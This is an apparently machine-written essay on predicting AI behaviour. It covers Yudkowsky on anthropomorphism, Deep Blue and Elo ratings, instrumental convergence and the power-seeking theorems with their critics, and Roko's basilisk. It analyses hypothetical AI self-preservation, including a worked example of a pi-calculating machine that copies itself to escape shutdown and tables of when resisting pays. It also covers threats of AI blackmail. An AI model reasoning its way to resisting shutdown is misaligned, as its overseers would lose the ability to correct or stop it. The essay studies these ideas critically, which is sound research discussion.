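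Some people objected that engineers might have to evolve an AI, which would then acquire human instincts. Yudkowsky answered that evolution produces a trait only where it helps. If engineers tested each program alone on a set of problems and kept the best, self-flattering beliefs would not raise a program's score. The most likely result would be a program whose goal is to solve problems.

The argument matters to people who try to correct their own biases, because they know how hard it is to stop favouring themselves. Yudkowsky noticed that even committed altruists assumed an AI would have to struggle in the same way, wrongly attributing a real human weakness to every mind.

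### A procedure for checking predictions

Yudkowsky's examples all follow the same procedure, though he does not present it as one. He names a human trait, asks what produced it in people, and then asks whether the way engineers build the machine would produce it too. For each trait below, he answers that writing a program would not produce it by accident. But the machine might still behave the same way for another reason.

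| Trait | Likely origin in people | Why a machine might still act this way |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting back | It discouraged further attacks | It calculates that this will deter people |
| Selfishness | Evolution acted mainly on individuals | It must keep working to reach its goal |
| Loyalty to friends | People preferred loyal allies | It still needs help from people |
| Flattering beliefs about oneself | Sincere boasters won support | It boasts to win support, without believing the boast |

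The last column is needed because people who consider only where a trait came from may expect a machine without human instincts to be harmless. A machine that feels no anger can still do everything an angry person would do, if it has a reason to.

The procedure also depends on knowing where the human trait came from and how the machine was made, and people may not know either. Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and hard to test, including the one about the four candidates. In 2001, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would largely design an AI's goals and would therefore notice if they were adding an instinct for revenge. But developers now train AI systems on examples and often cannot say what the training has put into them.

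Finally, the procedure can only remove a bad reason for expecting a trait. If someone expects an AI to be vengeful merely because people are, the procedure shows that the prediction has no support, but the prediction could still be true.

### What Yudkowsky later rejected

Yudkowsky soon stopped recommending *Creating Friendly AI* as a whole. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the earlier text's account of what a friendly AI should try to do. The new proposal was roughly that the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. When Yudkowsky circulated his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he asked people to redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI* to the new chapter on AI.

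Yudkowsky later decided that he had not followed his own warning against anthropomorphism far enough. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls writing a long paper in 2002 that he thought was about AI but that described how human intelligence works. When a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether he was keeping too close to the human design, Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. He later considered this reply an excuse. He writes that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers, but that understanding flight lets them build one in many shapes.

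A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. It involved a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without thinking or evolving. Until then, he had compared only human intelligence with natural selection. With a third example, he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Thinking of an agent with goals had tempted him to imagine that it would also be wise enough to question them, but a process that only steers the future could steer it towards anything, including a universe full of paperclips.

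In 2001, Yudkowsky had recommended friendly AI as a precaution, without being sure that a superintelligence could have a worthless goal. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he concluded in late 2002 that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He also admits that he had believed the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". This was both wishful thinking and anthropomorphism, since he had assumed that great intelligence would bring the good judgment he admired in people.

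Yudkowsky's new idea may contain an assumption of its own. Under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process of the kind he described, and that engineers need not build one just because it is mathematically simple. Roko gave the example of a program that switches a tiny world between two states forever, without preferring either. Another reader answered that the program might prefer the switching. Roko replied that anyone can invent such a preference for any behaviour. If every machine counts as pursuing some goal, the description is always true but useless for prediction. Otherwise, someone has to show that a superintelligence would pursue one.

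### The opposite mistake

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An essay in its online supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, adds an error opposite to the anthropomorphism described in 2001. Mechanomorphism means assuming without argument that an AI must behave like a stereotypical, unthinking machine. One of their examples is the belief, still held by some people in 2020, that no computer could ever make a picture that a fairly knowledgeable audience would mistake for human art.

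In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguished stories about a resentful spirit that deliberately twists a wish from stories about a golem, a clay servant that ruins its task by misunderstanding it, for instance by digging a ditch ten miles long. He pointed out that a person who decides to cross a street does not pave it over by mistake, so a mind can understand what an instruction means.

The essay distinguishes understanding from caring more clearly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine that was very good at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it would not care. They expect a disaster, but they reject the argument that an AI will destroy humanity by blindly carrying on with its task, never knowing that humanity wanted something else. They also reject the argument that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work. They deserve credit for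 discarding bad arguments for their own conclusion, a practice that people who study bias recommend more often than they follow.

A person can make both mistakes at once. In the film *The Matrix*, the machines regard human emotion with disgust, which is itself an emotion. The writers seem to have reasoned that machines have no feelings and must therefore despise creatures that do.

*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* offers a possible cause for the second error. Our ancestors had to tell animals from everything else, and the brain seems to handle the two separately. Some patients with brain damage can no longer recognise animals but still recognise objects, while others have the reverse problem. A computer that plans may not fit either category. These cases show that the brain makes this distinction, but not that the distinction causes mistakes about computers. The paper presents the explanation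 as speculation.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend studying how engineers made the AI and how it behaves. Observing behaviour is a useful addition, because *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) relied on origins alone. It also guards against misuse of the two labels. Someone who predicts that an AI will act vengefully because it has done so in tests is not anthropomorphising, even if the prediction sounds human. The same standard applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's own prediction that a superintelligence will be indifferent to people and kill them while pursuing its own goals. Showing that it need not hate or misunderstand people leaves many other possibilities, so they need separate arguments about training to show that indifference is the likely one.

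Creating Friendly AI also argues that the errors are alike in a way that is easy to miss. Someone who insists that a machine can't do something may be picturing a human mind with the feelings taken out, and expecting the rest to work badly. This is like expecting a robot arm to fail without blood because a human arm would. The paper attributes this mistake to the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him.

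## Chess computers: predicting a mind stronger than one's own

Chess can be used to test predictions about machines that outperform people, because every game has a result. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978, and he won. *Chess and Informatics* records the bet and also reports that the computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. A year later an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer would one day hold the title. According to *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said that no program would ever surpass human intelligence, which for him included intuition and imagination. Unlike Levy, Kasparov set no time limit on his prediction, which failed eight years later.

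### The pawn that Deep Blue gave up

On 10 February 1996, in the first game of a match against Kasparov, IBM's computer Deep Blue moved a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In return, the computer got a more open board and damaged his pawn structure. Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, an essay for *Time*, that he might have offered the pawn himself but had thought a computer never would, because computers judge positions mainly by counting material. He lost the game. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated every line far enough to see that it would win the pawn back six moves later, so by its own count it was not losing any material.

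Kasparov was right that the machine counted material and had no feel for pawns, but he wrongly assumed that a player without that feel could not find the move.

Kasparov's knowledge of the machine helped him in the remaining games. He changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, which would not have troubled a human opponent, and avoided positions that gave the computer a definite goal to calculate towards. He won the match 4–2 (Arbital, *Deep Blue*) and guessed that he had a few years left before computers surpassed him.

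Fifteen months later, in May 1997, an improved Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5. It examined 200 million positions a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* in The New York Review of Books. Kasparov kept his title because he had not staked it on the match, as Chabris explains in *Brave New Chess World*. Computer experts had also underestimated how soon machines would challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott admits telling his students after the 1996 match that this would take many more years.

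### Vinge's puzzle

Someone who could name each of Deep Blue's moves in advance could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. It seems to follow that nobody can predict a player much stronger than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* names the idea after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

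The principle covers only people who predict without a machine's help. IBM's programmers could learn the next move by running the program, but the program would then be working out the move for them. The principle also fails in very simple games. Most adults know the best play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not surprise them with a better one.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that one can often predict the result without predicting the moves. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's likely move from a lesser grandmaster's, since in both cases he can only look for the best move himself. But he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

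He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. To be confident, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* separates the two kinds of prediction with a thought experiment. A spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for any single move is the same for both programs, but the forecast for the whole game is very different because RandomBlue will eventually blunder.

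The spectator should also assume that an unexpected move is probably bad if RandomBlue made it, but probably better than the spectator realised if Deep Blue did. Yudkowsky noted in a commentary published by the Future of Life Institute that professional Go players learned this from the program AlphaGo, whose strong moves they took for mistakes.

### A forecast with no moves in it

Chess players have a formula for such forecasts, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Each player has a rating based on past results. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

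E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, and E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, A should collect about 91 points, perhaps from 82 wins and 18 draws. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. No move appears anywhere in the formula.

The formula also shows that the 1997 match proved little about which player was stronger. A player who is 58 points stronger would score 3.5 out of six on average, but two equal players often finish a six-game match one point apart. Programs have since become much stronger and now clearly play better than any human.

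A single rating can't fully describe a player's skill. *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) quotes a story in which a character explains that real skill consists of many small differences that mostly, but not always, favour the same player. Kasparov's tactics in 1996 exploited one of the exceptions. More importantly, ratings are calculated from games already played, so a superintelligence that has played none has no rating.

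### From the chessboard to the world

People can apply Yudkowsky's answer to a superintelligence only if they know what it is trying to achieve. Otherwise, calling it a superintelligence tells them very little about what it will do. *The Futility of Intelligence* makes this objection by replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in claims about what an AI will do and asking whether the reader has lost any information. "Kasparov will win" rules out a vast number of final positions, but "a superintelligence will find a way" rules out hardly anything until someone specifies its goal.

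Omohundro argues in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would all protect themselves and acquire resources. This offers a way to predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its goal. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to make paperclips or, in an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. But Bostrom also argues that some instrumental goals would help with nearly all final goals, which he calls instrumental convergence. Besides survival and resources, he and Omohundro both list self-improvement and keeping the final goal unchanged.

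Survival is the easiest case to see. The traffic-control AI cannot reduce jams once it is switched off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from Atari video games, where staying alive helps both a program that tries to finish the game and one that only seeks out new sights.

Preserving its current goal is a less obvious aim for a machine to have. A machine that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if someone changes its goal, so the change is a loss by the goal it has now.

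### A machine that calculates pi

Suppose a machine's only goal is to have as many digits of pi as possible by the end of the week, and it calculates 10 trillion a day. Its operators plan to switch it off after the first day. It can comply and end with 10 trillion digits, or try to copy itself to another computer. The attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, the machine will reach 70 trillion digits, and if it fails, the operators will delete everything. The expected result of trying is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 0 = 35 trillion digits, which is more than the 10 trillion from complying, so the machine tries. It would do so at any chance of success above one in seven.

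The same comparison applies to a machine whose goal is to plant trees or make paperclips, provided that running longer would produce more of them. It also applies if the operators plan to leave the pi machine running but switch it to calculating the square root of two, since it would again end with only 10 trillion digits of pi.

Small changes to the example reverse the decision:

| Situation | Value of complying | Value of resisting |
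|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 35 |
| The attempt has only a 10% chance of success | 10 | 7 |
| The machine needs only 10 trillion digits | 10 | 5 |
| If it complies, an identical machine takes over at once | 70 | 35 |
| It values obedience as much as 30 trillion digits | 40 | 35 |

Whether acquiring resources helps the machine also depends on its circumstances. Suppose it could spend a day acquiring a second computer and then work twice as fast. With d days left, it would calculate 10d trillion digits without the second computer and 20(d − 1) trillion with it. Over a week, the second computer would raise the total from 70 trillion to 120 trillion, but a machine that acquired one with only one day left would calculate nothing. Gallow makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, which would be delayed if it stopped to develop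 advanced technology.

So the argument needs an agent that has a goal about the future it can always satisfy further, values nothing else enough to hold back, and has a good chance of success. Whether a real machine would meet these conditions depends on how people build it and on its situation.

### What the chessboard leaves out

Deep Blue had a definite aim and enough skill to beat the world champion, but it did not try to stop IBM from switching it off, because it searched only chess moves. An aim and great skill are therefore not enough to produce self-preservation. The machine must also represent itself as something that people can switch off, and have some means of preventing that.

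Chess also has fixed rules, so Kasparov knew every legal move even if he could not tell which one Deep Blue would choose. Outside the game, a superintelligence might use methods that nobody has thought of or run into obstacles that nobody knows about. A forecaster can be confident that the friend with the car will reach the airport partly because thousands of people have driven there before.

Even within games, people have misjudged which instrumental goals a strong player will pursue. Material is the nearest thing to a resource in chess, and nearly any plan goes better with more of it, but Deep Blue gave up a pawn for six moves. Go players expected a strong opponent to build a visible early lead in territory. AlphaGo aimed only to win, and it did so without that lead. Both resources are useful in most games, but the experts could not predict from this what the machine would do in the game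 they were watching.

### Theorems about keeping one's options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues looked for a mathematical version of the argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), they consider an agent that moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and gives less weight to later rewards. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight they keep. The power of a state s is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

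Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward from following the best policy. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward in the current state, because power concerns the future. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

They prove that one state has at least as much power as another, for most rewards, if the futures it offers include a copy of the other's futures, meaning the same pattern of visits with the states relabelled. They also prove that, for most rewards, an action leading to the larger set of futures is at least as likely to be best as one leading to the smaller set, provided the agent cannot reach either set by any other action. "Most" here means that if one shuffles the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

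Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one permanent state, or enter a room and settle in either of two other permanent states. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and the agent will choose the state worth 3. That state is in the room in four of the six assignments, so the agent avoids shutdown in two thirds of them. If the room had nine permanent states, the agent would avoid shutdown in nine tenths of the assignments.

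Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that sufficiently patient agents would probably gather resources at everyone else's expense.

### Useful to have, but not always worth seeking

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks Bostrom is too quick to assume that an agent will pursue what would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Some people answer that a superintelligence would have to give up little to acquire resources. Gallow replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this answer already assumes something about its desires. People who warn against projecting human motives onto machines should take that reply seriously.

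Gallow then supposes an agent's desires are random and asks whether it would choose a given act from n options with probability above 1/n. He finds that the agent favours acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to survive, acquire resources or improve itself. But his results may not apply to the machines people will build, because his agent may value two nearly identical worlds quite differently, whereas most real goals give similar outcomes similar values.

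Even the tendency to preserve desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent that drops a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. A critic in the LessWrong thread on the paper answers that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present preferences. The pi machine is one such AI. The critic's reply makes goal preservation likely for such machines, but only by adding an assumption about their design.

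In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals and asks how far agents would go to get it. He would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every rival.

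Thorstad also criticizes the counting behind the theorems. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten permanent states and the room still has two, Dreamland contains the highest reward in ten of every twelve shuffles. By the reasoning used to argue that agents avoid shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland.

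A clever agent would presumably see that counting one flock is much like counting another. But then the number of states does not predict its choice, which undermines the original result too. This is a serious problem for applying the theorems to real machines, because the answer depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting the ways an agent's values could be shuffled is little guide to how it will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two acts would make him a robber, and if blackmail and murder were added to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal. None of this makes him more likely to commit a crime, because he did not get his values at random from his upbringing. A trained machine does not get its values at random either, so he is right that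 counting shuffles is little guide to its behavior. But he also expects a superintelligence to learn morality well enough to prefer shutting down to disempowering humanity. This is less secure, since a machine could understand morality perfectly and still not act on it.

### What survives the criticism

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument against objections from Gallow and from an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are completely unknown, so every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. One position gives the agent more power than another if it could bring about everything it could from the other position, and more. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Staying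 on usually gives an agent more power than being switched off, because it can generally get the same results by doing nothing.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney shows that power is then often no basis for predicting what an agent will choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5 and leaves each of the others at 1/5. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome, with utilities of 0, 1 and 1, has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 4/5 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, has an expected utility of 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Predicting which option an agent will prefer therefore requires knowing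 which kind of agent it is.

The prediction is strongest for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would give the agent reason to seek that power, unless the agent's prospects were already excellent or the attempt had severe downsides. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, the argument predicts much less. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings.

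Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be enough to worry people. This is a fair answer to critics who want proof of danger before taking it seriously. But his theorems do not show that the chance is 50%, because they concern agents with unknown goals, and he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

### The claims that this method can support

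Predicting a player's results without predicting its moves works best when people know the player's aim and have a record of its skill. Someone who cannot play chess can safely predict that the best program will beat any human, and a human win would disprove the prediction. The method does not support a detailed story about how a superintelligence would take over, because such a story depends on predicting specific moves.

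When a machine's goal is unknown, the method supports conditional claims. For example, a machine will prefer to stay on if its goal requires it to keep running, nobody else will finish the work, and nothing it values weighs against resisting shutdown. Engineers can use such a claim because they can try to change each condition. The claim that a superintelligence will disempower humanity requires further evidence about the goals that training produces, the machine's opportunities, and how heavily it would weigh the drawbacks of taking them.

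## Roko's basilisk: an attempt to work out what a superintelligence would do to us

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that an AI built to be good might punish people who had known that humanity was in danger but had not given all they could to help. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the AI would supposedly single out people who had heard the argument.

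### The post and the ban

Roko wrote for people who donated to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. He imagined an AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition, the goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 for a friendly AI. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the community's own account, he raised the "ominous possibility" that such an AI would have committed itself to punishing informed donors who held back any of their disposable income.

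According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on the critical wiki RationalWiki, Roko was an intern at Yudkowsky's institute when he offered worried donors a way out. They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate the winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and donate the money. When someone asked whether he was doing this himself, Roko answered "sure".

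Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal, because it might use threats. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Many later accounts reversed his argument and presented it as an attempt to frighten people into donating.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think about such blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. Within four hours he had deleted the post and its comments, and he banned the topic from the site. The ban, which lasted until October 2015, made the idea famous, and for several years most people learned about it from RationalWiki. Much of what the moderators deleted refuted the idea, so the ban also hid those arguments from the anxious readers who most needed them.

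### How much distress there was

Roko's post mentioned one person at the institute who had already had terrible nightmares about the idea, so the post cannot have caused them. That person later explained, through another member of the community, that they had sometimes been anxious about this general kind of scenario but had never had anything like a nervous breakdown. Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", but gave no number or details. In 2012 a New York newspaper repeated a rumour that one reader had had a breakdown, and later accounts changed this to several readers.

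The evidence of milder distress is better. RationalWiki says its editors wrote their article because worried LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. Roko wrote in December 2010 that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 8.8% of the 1,606 people who answered had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and another 11.8% had felt it only because they worried about everything. Of the 1,518 people who gave the longest time they had spent worrying, 25 said a week or more. The answers are not fully consistent, since 804 people reported at least a few seconds of worry but only 331 reported any anxiety. The respondents also chose to take part, and the survey probably missed anyone whom the idea had driven away from the site. It seems that a small number of people suffered for a week or more, but nobody has documented a breakdown.

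Only 5% of those who answered thought Roko's argument was correct, but some critics present it as the community's doctrine. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* calls it a "belief" and traces it to Yudkowsky's website. However, anyone with an account could post there, and Yudkowsky had deleted Roko's post.

### The argument

Roko's reasoning was dense and continued into the comments. Its main steps were roughly these:

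1. A benevolent superintelligence would want people to have built it sooner, because about 150,000 people die every day that it might have saved.
2. Some people alive today can predict what policy it would follow.
3. If they predict that it would punish those who knew about the danger and did not help, they will help more.
4. A policy of punishment would therefore bring the superintelligence into existence sooner and save many lives at the expense of a few.
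5. So it would adopt that policy and carry it out.

Some of the people the superintelligence wanted to punish might be dead by the time it existed. It would then punish a simulation of them, so the threat works only on people who care what happens to a copy of themselves.

The oddest part of the argument is that a future decision is supposed to influence the past. Roko took this idea from a dispute about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

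Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, each player should choose the action that causes the best result. Defecting pays $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other player defects, so both defect and end up with $1. But if the players are exact copies of each other and know it, they will make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so defecting seems foolish.

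The copies need not be exact. If the other player makes the same choice as you with probability p, you can expect 10p dollars from cooperating and p + 15(1 − p) dollars from defecting. Cooperating is better if p is above 62.5%. Neither choice causes the other, but both come from the same way of thinking, so your choice is evidence about what the other player will do. Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

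Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, which lets two players cooperate in this way if both follow it and both know that they do. Neither has to affect the other physically, so they could be far apart in space or time. People call such a bargain acausal trade.

Roko saw that the same reasoning might allow blackmail. The Alignment Forum entry explains this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice has read his program, which would make him reward her if she leaves him a large sum of money and harm her if she doesn't. If she is certain that someone will run the program, she has a reason to pay before Bob exists.

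If Bob followed causal decision theory, the threat would be empty. By the time he existed, Alice would already have made her decision, so he would not waste resources punishing her. Alice could see this in his program and keep her money.

### Why the superintelligence would not carry out the threat

LessWrong commenters objected at once that a superintelligence would have no reason to punish anyone, because once it exists, punishment uses resources and cannot make it exist any earlier. This objection is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory. But as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014, people who believe that copies of an agent should cooperate with each other cannot rely on it, because they have already accepted that an agent can have reason to keep to a policy whose benefits it does not cause.

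His main objection is that the AI would do better to bluff. It wants people to believe that it will punish them, and it gains nothing further by actually doing so unless they can tell the difference. Let a be the chance that a person gives in if the threat is real, and b the chance that the person gives in if it is a bluff. Let V be what the AI gains when someone gives in, and c what it costs to punish someone who doesn't. Compared with bluffing, a real threat gives the AI an extra

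(a − b) × V − (1 − a) × c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 5. Alice has read Bob's program, so she pays if the threat is real (a = 1) and not if it is a bluff (b = 0), and Bob gains 100 by being sincere. Someone who has only read Roko's post can't inspect any program, so their chance of giving in is the same whether or not the AI is bluffing. If that chance is 30%, the first term is zero and the AI loses 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 by carrying out the threat.

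Roko's argument therefore works only if a person today knows the mind of a superintelligence about as well as Alice knows Bob's program. A weak chess player cannot even predict a strong program's next move. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. This is the most convincing objection because it applies even if timeless decision theory is correct.

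Some people think a version of the threat could still succeed. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong user grants that the AI Roko described is unlikely to exist, but warns anxious readers that reading on could help bring about what they fear. People can give in to imaginary threats, but fear makes them more likely to give in to bluffs as well as real threats, so it does not by itself give an AI a reason to punish anyone.

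A person can also decide never to give in. Then a and b are both zero, and the AI can only lose by punishing. Yudkowsky proposed this in his first angry reply, saying people should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail. He later gave a related example in which two people divide $10. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average and has no reason to make the demand.

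Refusing blackmail is sensible advice, but nobody has proved that an ideal reasoner would follow it. According to the Alignment Forum, the relevant decision theories are not fully worked out, and no one has formally shown whether an agent using them would give in to blackmail. The objection about bluffing does not depend on this question.

Yudkowsky also denied that an AI with this goal would even consider such a policy. Torture and threats go against what most people value, so an AI that did what people would want on reflection would not use them. Roko had expected the AI to reason like a strict utilitarian and accept the suffering of a few for the good of many. If Roko was right, he had found a fault in the proposed goal, and the AI's makers could choose a different one.

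### Other minds with opposite demands

The argument also covers only one possible superintelligence. Another might hate having been created and punish everyone who helped. RationalWiki credits Yudkowsky with pointing out, in the original discussion, that an AI with opposite demands was just as easy to imagine. A person who obeys one risks punishment by the other.

Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The wager ignores the possibility of a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. The anthropologist Beth Singler compares the two arguments in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* and treats the basilisk as implicit religion, a secular commitment that takes a religious form. Roko accepted in 2020 that this "many gods" objection defeats his argument.

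In 2010, when a commenter suggested that even a one-in-a-billion probability for the AI was too high, he answered that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10⁴¹ lives, which would outweigh almost anything. But the same multiplication gives an equally strong reason to obey an AI with the opposite demands, so it cannot be used to decide what to do.

The two possibilities may not be equally likely, because people were trying to build a friendly AI and nobody was trying to build one that punished its supporters. But the people who wanted a friendly AI did not want one that tortured donors either. Yudkowsky said he would have built a different AI if he had expected a design to do this.

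The science fiction writer Charles Stross, from outside the community, raised another objection in 2013. If the superintelligence develops by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people alive now contribute to it only indirectly. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children. This is a good argument that the punishment would be unjust, but Roko had already conceded that.

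### What Yudkowsky said he had believed

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's scenario. He had thought it obvious that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition would not torture people for having heard an idea. But he had feared that another version of the argument might work, and he thought it wrong to publish any version because none could benefit its readers. He was also shocked that Roko, who thought the idea might be dangerous, had posted it publicly. He called his outburst foolish and the deletion "a huge mistake".

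His words from 2010 only partly fit this account. He wrote that he doubted anyone, including himself, knew enough for the blackmail to work. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more reason to do "extremely evil things", and he did not say that the scenario itself was wrong, which he later admitted he should have made clear. Readers could reasonably conclude that he believed it.

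Yudkowsky's rule was to delete any potentially dangerous idea that had no benefit, however unlikely the danger. This rule overlooks the benefit of letting people find the flaws in an idea that already frightens them. Even in 2014, he withheld some of his objections to the basilisk in case the ones he had published turned out to be mistaken.

### A human threat in technical language

Roko gave the AI a goal and argued that punishment would serve it, rather than making the common anthropomorphic mistake of assuming that an AI would be vengeful. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly in *Creating Friendly AI* when he asked what hitting back would achieve for a machine. Each step of Roko's argument seems to be about incentives, not human nature.

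Even if no step of Roko's argument relies on the AI having human motives, human assumptions influenced which possibility he examined. If a future AI could influence people today through its policy, it could promise to reward those who helped. A benevolent AI would presumably prefer this, and nothing in the decision theory favours punishment. But threats from a powerful ruler who demands total devotion are easy to imagine because they are familiar from politics and religion. The people who mattered most to the imagined AI were also the donors and researchers in Roko's own circle.

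The number of steps should also have made people more doubtful. RationalWiki lists about a dozen conditions that must all hold, including that the AI can reconstruct a person accurately and has no better use for its resources. If each has a 60% chance of holding given the others, the chance that all twelve hold is 0.6¹², or about 1 in 460. That is close to Roko's December 2010 estimate of roughly 1 in 500 for the harm he feared. But some conditions deserve far less than 60%, especially the one that a person today can tell a superintelligence's real threat from a bluff.

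Roko called his scenario only a possibility, but then said he was acting on it. A story with a dozen uncertain parts frightened readers who knew about the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky, who had warned others about such stories, banned the topic for five years because of a possible version of the scenario that nobody had found.

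## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: two opponents of bias who did not agree

By late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had each spent two years writing about human error on the blog Overcoming Bias. That November and December they argued there about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is a nickname for a very fast rise in a machine's abilities.

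According to Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should work on making it friendly. Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first from emulations (copies of human brains running on computers), while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write it directly.

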